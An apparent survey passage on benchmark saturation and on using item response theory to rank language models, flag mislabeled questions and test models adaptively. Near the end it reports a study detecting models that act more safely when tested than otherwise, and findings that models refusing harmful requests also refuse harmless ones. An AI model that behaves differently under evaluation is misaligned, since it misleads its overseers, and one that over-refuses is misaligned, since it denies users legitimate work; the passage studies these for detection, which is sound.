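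There is less evidence on how long adversarial benchmarks last. ANLI's third round has outlasted SQuAD 2.0, but these are different tasks. Akhtar and colleagues provide a broader comparison in their study of 60 benchmarks. They measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

1. Take the square root of the number of test examples, so that very large test sets don't dominate the results. For 10,000 examples, this gives 100.
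2. Estimate the uncertainty in the gap. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/100), or about 0.044.
3. Divide the gap by the uncertainty: 0.02/0.044 is about 0.45.
4. Square the result and calculate e to the power of minus that number. This gives a saturation index of about 0.82.

An index of 1 means the top models are indistinguishable, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. With the same scores but only 1,000 examples, the index would be about 0.94. Their finding that benchmarks with larger test sets are less saturated therefore comes partly from how they define the index.

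They also found more saturation in older benchmarks. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant. Private test sets made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had them. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

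None of this tests the prediction about Dynabench. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and adversarial collection, and mention Dynabench as a design that should resist saturation, but none of the six hypotheses they tested was about adversarial collection. The result for expert-made benchmarks is encouraging for Dynabench, which hoped to recruit linguists, but experts can write hard questions without a target model, so the result doesn't show that adversarial collection helps.

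Benchmark updates also have to keep pace with improvements in models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that the time and cost of writing and checking new tasks make this difficult. It proposes getting more information from old tasks by comparing how models solve them. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions to easy tasks, then used its judgments to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was about a fifth that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of earlier ones.

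That baseline is easy to beat, and the method was unreliable on mathematics and science, where it did no better than the baseline in four of ten comparisons. If the method becomes more reliable, saturated static benchmarks will stay useful longer, and there will be less reason to pay for new rounds of adversarial examples.

### How well static benchmarks rank models

Kiela and colleagues thought the main obstacle to adopting Dynabench was probably that results on a changing benchmark are hard to compare. They replied that researchers already cope with this in machine translation, where a competition uses new test data every year and nobody expects scores from 2014 and 2016 to be comparable.

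But if static benchmarks already rank models correctly, there is less need to replace them. Jia co-authored a study of this question, *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee et al., 2021), which appeared online shortly before the Dynabench paper and at the ACL conference in 2023. The study examined whether methods that work well on popular benchmarks such as SQuAD also work well on others, or whether years of competition had produced methods that suit only the popular ones.

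Liu and colleagues took 32 question-answering benchmarks and 20 modeling approaches from 2016 to 2020, each a combination of a model design and a training procedure. They trained every approach on each benchmark's training set and scored it on that benchmark's test questions. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the approaches using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twenty approaches form 190 pairs, so if two benchmarks rank 171 pairs in the same order and 19 in opposite orders, the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, which Liu and colleagues treat as the approximate threshold for high agreement.

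| Benchmark compared with SQuAD | How it differs from SQuAD | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Shorter passages and questions | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | News articles; writers saw only summaries | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | Real search queries | 0.84 |
| DROP | Numerical reasoning; writers had to fool a model | 0.77 |

The rankings were similar even though the questions came from very different sources. The correlation with DROP is the lowest, but the two benchmarks still rank about 88% of pairs in the same order. Cutting SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 examples to 20,000 hardly changed its ranking (0.94). Some automatically generated fill-in-the-blank tests also produced rankings close to SQuAD's.

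One exception was bAbI, a set of artificial tasks about a simulated toy world, where rankings agreed poorly with those on benchmarks that people had written. Another exception was ReCoRD, which excluded every question that a strong model of the time answered correctly. Rankings on ReCoRD and SQuAD differed for approaches weaker than that model but largely agreed for stronger ones. This single case suggests that removing the questions that one model can answer distorts comparisons among weaker models more than among stronger ones.

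These results narrow the 2021 critique by showing that SQuAD was still a good guide to which methods worked better on other question-answering benchmarks, even though it had shortcuts and its scores overstated how well models could read. In 2020, a researcher could usually have relied on it to choose between two quite different methods.

Liu and colleagues retrained each approach for every benchmark, so their results don't refute the critique of the scores themselves. They note that a model trained only on SQuAD does poorly on other benchmarks. A high rank on SQuAD therefore doesn't show how a particular trained model handles unfamiliar input, which someone who wants to deploy it needs to know.

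The 20 approaches also range from models that predate BERT to much stronger ones such as ELECTRA, so many of the gaps between them are large. Agreement on pairs of models that far apart is weak evidence that static benchmarks can correctly order the top few models on a leaderboard, where the gaps may be a fraction of a point.

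## Scoring a leaderboard with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each test-taker and the characteristics of each question. In IRT, test-takers are called subjects and questions are called items. Rodriguez and colleagues applied IRT to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, where the subjects are language models.

### The formula

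The probability that a subject answers an item correctly is

p = λ / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

- θ is the subject's skill.
- β is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as skill.
- γ is the item's discriminability, or how sharply the chance of a right answer rises as skill passes difficulty.
- λ is the item's feasibility, the highest chance that any subject has of getting it right. If the answer key is wrong, λ may be close to 0.

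A simpler version fixes λ at 1. The simplest, the Rasch model, also fixes γ at 1, so only the gap between skill and difficulty matters.

Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the formula with Ken, who is good at trivia and has a skill of 4, and Burt, whose skill is 2. Suppose γ and λ are both 1 and the item's difficulty is 2.5. Ken's chance of a right answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.82, and Burt's is 1/(1 + e^(0.5)), or 0.38.

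All these numbers are unknown at the start, so a program begins with broad guesses and adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the actual answers as well as possible. For SQuAD 2.0, this took about two minutes on a desktop computer.

### How the formula changes a ranking

IRT can reorder models because it gives some items more weight than others. If λ is 1, the item parameters are known, and every subject answers every item, a subject's estimated skill depends only on the sum of γ over the items it got right.

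For example, if four items have γ of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2, a subject that gets items 1, 2 and 3 right has a sum of 3. A subject that gets items 1, 3 and 4 right has a sum of 4.5 and ranks higher, although both scored 75%.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, derive this relationship and show it in real data. They used politics questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and scored each model by the probability it gave to the right option. Some models had similar average scores but different estimated skills, and many derivatives of Mistral's models formed a separate band. Weighting the averages by discriminability nearly merged the bands.

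Difficulty alone doesn't change the ranking of subjects that answer the same items. If γ is the same for every item, a subject that gets a hard item right and an easy one wrong has the same estimated skill as one that does the reverse, because the mistake on the easy item counts against the subject as much as the right answer to the hard item counts in its favor. Difficulty matters when subjects answer different items, because 75% on a hard set indicates more skill than 75% on an easy one.

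The plain average therefore also relies on an assumption. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show that if the average contains all the information in the answers about a subject's ability, the Rasch model must hold, which gives every item equal weight.

### Which items are informative

Fisher information measures how much one answer to an item narrows the estimate of a subject's skill. When λ is 1, it equals γ²p(1 − p), so it is highest when the subject has an even chance of getting the item right, and it rises with the square of discriminability.

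With γ at 1, items of difficulty 0.5, 2.5 and 6.5 carry about 0.03, 0.15 and 0.07 units of information about Ken. He will almost certainly get the first right and the last wrong, so those two answers add little information.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the skill estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a hundred items of difficulty 2.5, the standard error of Ken's estimate is about 0.26. Matching that with items of difficulty 0.5 would take more than 500 of them.

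### Tests on SQuAD 2.0

Rodriguez and colleagues used 161 models' answers to the 11,873 questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set, about 1.9 million answers in all. They also had answers to the official test set for 115 of the models.

They first checked whether IRT could predict if an answer was right. They hid 10% of the answers, fitted the formula to the rest and compared its predictions with those of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that could also use the text of the question and paragraph. Always predicting "right" would look accurate because 80.4% of all answers were right, so they mainly measured how well each method gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Every version of IRT beat every version of logistic regression, and the best logistic regression used only the IRT estimates as input.

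The second experiment tested whether IRT ranks models more consistently than accuracy does. The researchers drew pairs of separate samples from the development set, ranked the models on each and measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. They also compared rankings from small samples with those from the official test set. IRT rankings agreed better than accuracy rankings at every sample size, especially the small ones. For the pairs of development samples, however, IRT's advantage was often too noisy to be clearly significant.

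Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that IRT rankings are "modestly more reliable", but their results on the full data don't support this. The correlation between the development and test rankings was 0.953 for accuracy and 0.950 for IRT skill. With 115 models, that is a difference of about 10 of the 6,555 pairs of models. The advantage of IRT on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore limited to small test sets.

Small test sets are useful when answers are expensive to annotate, so the third experiment compared five ways of choosing which items to annotate first. The researchers estimated the item parameters from 80% of the models, then ranked the remaining 20% using a growing set of items. They chose the items at random, by difficulty, by discriminability, by the sum of the two, or by Fisher information added up over the models.

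With few items, picking the hardest ones did worse than picking at random, while the other three methods did better than random. Nearly all models fail the hardest items, so these items barely distinguish one model from another, and some are hard only because the answer key is wrong. Picking items by Fisher information did less well at the very start, which Rodriguez and colleagues attribute to unstable early estimates of skill.

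Rodriguez and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept that may not generalize beyond SQuAD 2.0. IRT also requires each model's answer to each item, which often only a leaderboard's organizers have. It can't stop models from overfitting an old test set, so they recommend continually collecting new data, ideally by adversarial methods, and cite the Dynabench paper.

### Finding faulty questions

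The formula gives an item a negative γ when weak models get it right more often than strong ones, which may mean something is wrong with the item. To test this, Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 SQuAD 2.0 questions, ten from each of six groups, including the questions with the most negative γ, the highest γ and the greatest difficulty. Errors were much more common among questions with negative γ and those where IRT had mispredicted models' responses.

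This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the judgments were hard to make. Three of the researchers labeled each question correct, flawed or wrong, and their agreement was only 0.344 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The question with the most negative γ (−9.63) asks why demand for rentals decreased. The official answer is "demand for higher quality housing". But the paragraph says the number of good rental units fell, not the demand. Stronger models may have correctly treated the question as unanswerable.

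Later studies have tested the idea on many more questions. Truong and colleagues flagged questions on which success did not correlate with success on the rest of the benchmark. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions they inspected. Such flaws can greatly affect the top of a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, rose from third-lowest to second place on the math benchmark GSM8K after the benchmark's questions were revised.

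Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analyzed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Their formula includes feasibility and also a minimum chance of success from guessing. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's skill, using questions that stronger models tend to get right.
2. Fit the formula to each question twice, once assuming that an extremely able model would always agree with the answer key (λ = 1) and once assuming that it never would (λ = 0).
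3. Flag the question if the second version fits better.

Leaving aside debatable questions, 95% of the top 200 had wrong labels. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%, so IRT added only a little to counting strong models' disagreements.

Both figures also depend on an AI judge. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to determine which labels were wrong by combining the assessments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, they may mark a correct label as wrong, and the judge may do the same. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review.

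Wrong labels can also help expose contamination, because a model trained on the test set may reproduce its errors. Rodriguez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one overfitted SQuAD model, which did well on low-discriminability questions that were hard for the other models they compared. In Land and Bikel's data, Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' responses, matched 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data isn't public, so they couldn't check whether it included the questions.

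### Choosing items to suit each model

Rodriguez and colleagues chose one set of items for all the models they were ranking. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) choose a different set for each model, as some computerized exams do for students. They first estimated the difficulty and discriminability of each item from the answers of 102 language models. A new model then takes the test as follows:

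1. It answers a first item, which is the same for every model.
2. The program updates its estimate of the model's skill.
3. The program picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at that skill level. This is usually a harder item after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model has answered a set number of items.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models at many points during training, using six benchmarks. The table compares it with choosing items at random. "Rank error" is how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability. "Fluctuation" is how much scores jumped from one point in training to the next. Lower is better for both.

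| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 100 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, scored by IRT | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank error comes from IRT scoring, and this improvement shrinks as the test gets longer, as it did on SQuAD 2.0. The reduction in fluctuation comes mainly from choosing items for each model and is still large with 500 items. This makes the method especially useful to developers who need to check a model's progress often and cheaply. On MMLU, the method beat random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth as many items.

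The method also avoids most faulty questions, because they tend to have low discriminability. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

These results partly answer an earlier criticism by Madaan and colleagues, whose 2024 paper warned of a "false promise" of IRT because existing methods made scores fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the problem for two methods that give every model the same items. With 100 items, one of these methods had a fluctuation of 30.5, worse than random selection. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the fixed set of items causes the problem, not IRT itself.

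The item parameters go out of date as models improve. If all of the original 102 models got certain items wrong, their answers can't be used to rank those items by difficulty. A much stronger new model will quickly reach those items, and the estimate of its skill will be imprecise. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the parameters regularly with answers from newer models.

### Safety benchmarks

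Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also applied adaptive testing, using the Fluid Benchmarking method on six safety benchmarks. Such benchmarks test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a safe response counts as a "right" answer. The researchers measured success by Spearman's rank correlation between the method's ranking and the full benchmark's ranking, where 1 again means identical order.

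On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough for a correlation of 0.91 among ten models that the researchers had not used to estimate the item parameters. Wherever adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90, it needed at most a fifth of the items.

But adaptive testing did not always work better than choosing items at random. On HarmBench, the two worked about equally well. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items gave a correlation of 0.90, while adaptive testing was still at 0.82 after 3,000 items. The researchers had SafetyBench answers from only 29 models and set ten aside for testing, so they estimated the parameters of its 11,435 items from just 19 models. The small number of models may have contributed to the failure, although adaptive testing reached 0.90 on another benchmark with equally few.

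IRT can also reveal unusual behavior that an average would hide, because it can identify improbable patterns of answers, such as a model failing easy items but passing hard ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this to look for models that behave more safely during a test than they otherwise would. They instructed models to be extra cautious on only some HarmBench items. Their statistic detected at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models.

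### Few subjects, many of them related

Exam designers can often estimate item parameters from the answers of thousands of students. Most of the studies above had 100 to 200 models, many of which are variants of one another or share training data. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same model again reduces random noise but doesn't add a new subject. In their simulations, the error in the item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of subjects, so halving the error took four times as many subjects.

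Discriminability (γ) is especially hard to estimate. If an item perfectly separates the strong models from the weak ones, its best-fitting γ is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two groups and picked the 25 items with the highest γ in the first group. In the second group, those items kept only 28% of their discriminability on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding a penalty for extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. This instability affects rankings because each item is weighted by its γ.

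Discriminability also changes when a benchmark is translated. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted IRT to about 100 models' answers to translated versions of the same questions. On math problems in 11 languages, agreement between languages was 0.53 for the difficulty ranking of items but only 0.19 for discriminability, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so the differences between languages probably came from translation and not just from having too few models.

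The simplest formula, which uses only difficulty, may therefore be the safest for choosing items. Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of a translated version of MMLU and compared the resulting model rankings with those on the full set. For models not used in choosing the items, the typical correlation was 1.00 with this formula and 0.83 with one that also used discriminability.

Takayama and Shimizu's method can partly make up for a shortage of models by using the probability that a model gives to the right option, as well as whether its answer was right. In a simulation that started with 100 models and only right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 models without them. However, these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

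### One skill scale for many abilities

The formula gives each subject a single skill, so if γ is positive, a subject with higher skill must have a better chance on every item. Real models don't behave this way. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two models based on Llama 3 differed by only seven right answers in total, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

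The problem is worse for safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in models' estimated abilities across eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the two kinds of benchmark had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A high score on a single safety scale could therefore mean a model is too cautious to be useful.

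Attempts to solve this by giving each model several skills have had mixed results so far. Rodriguez and colleagues predicted hidden answers better with ten skills per model than with one, but had little success working out what the ten skills were. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several skills and settled on one scale for each benchmark.

A leaderboard that estimates several skills per model also needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can affect a model's rank more than small differences in accuracy. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on questions with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or option A. When they ranked the models with and without this contribution, two models that were 14 right answers apart moved hundreds of places in opposite directions.
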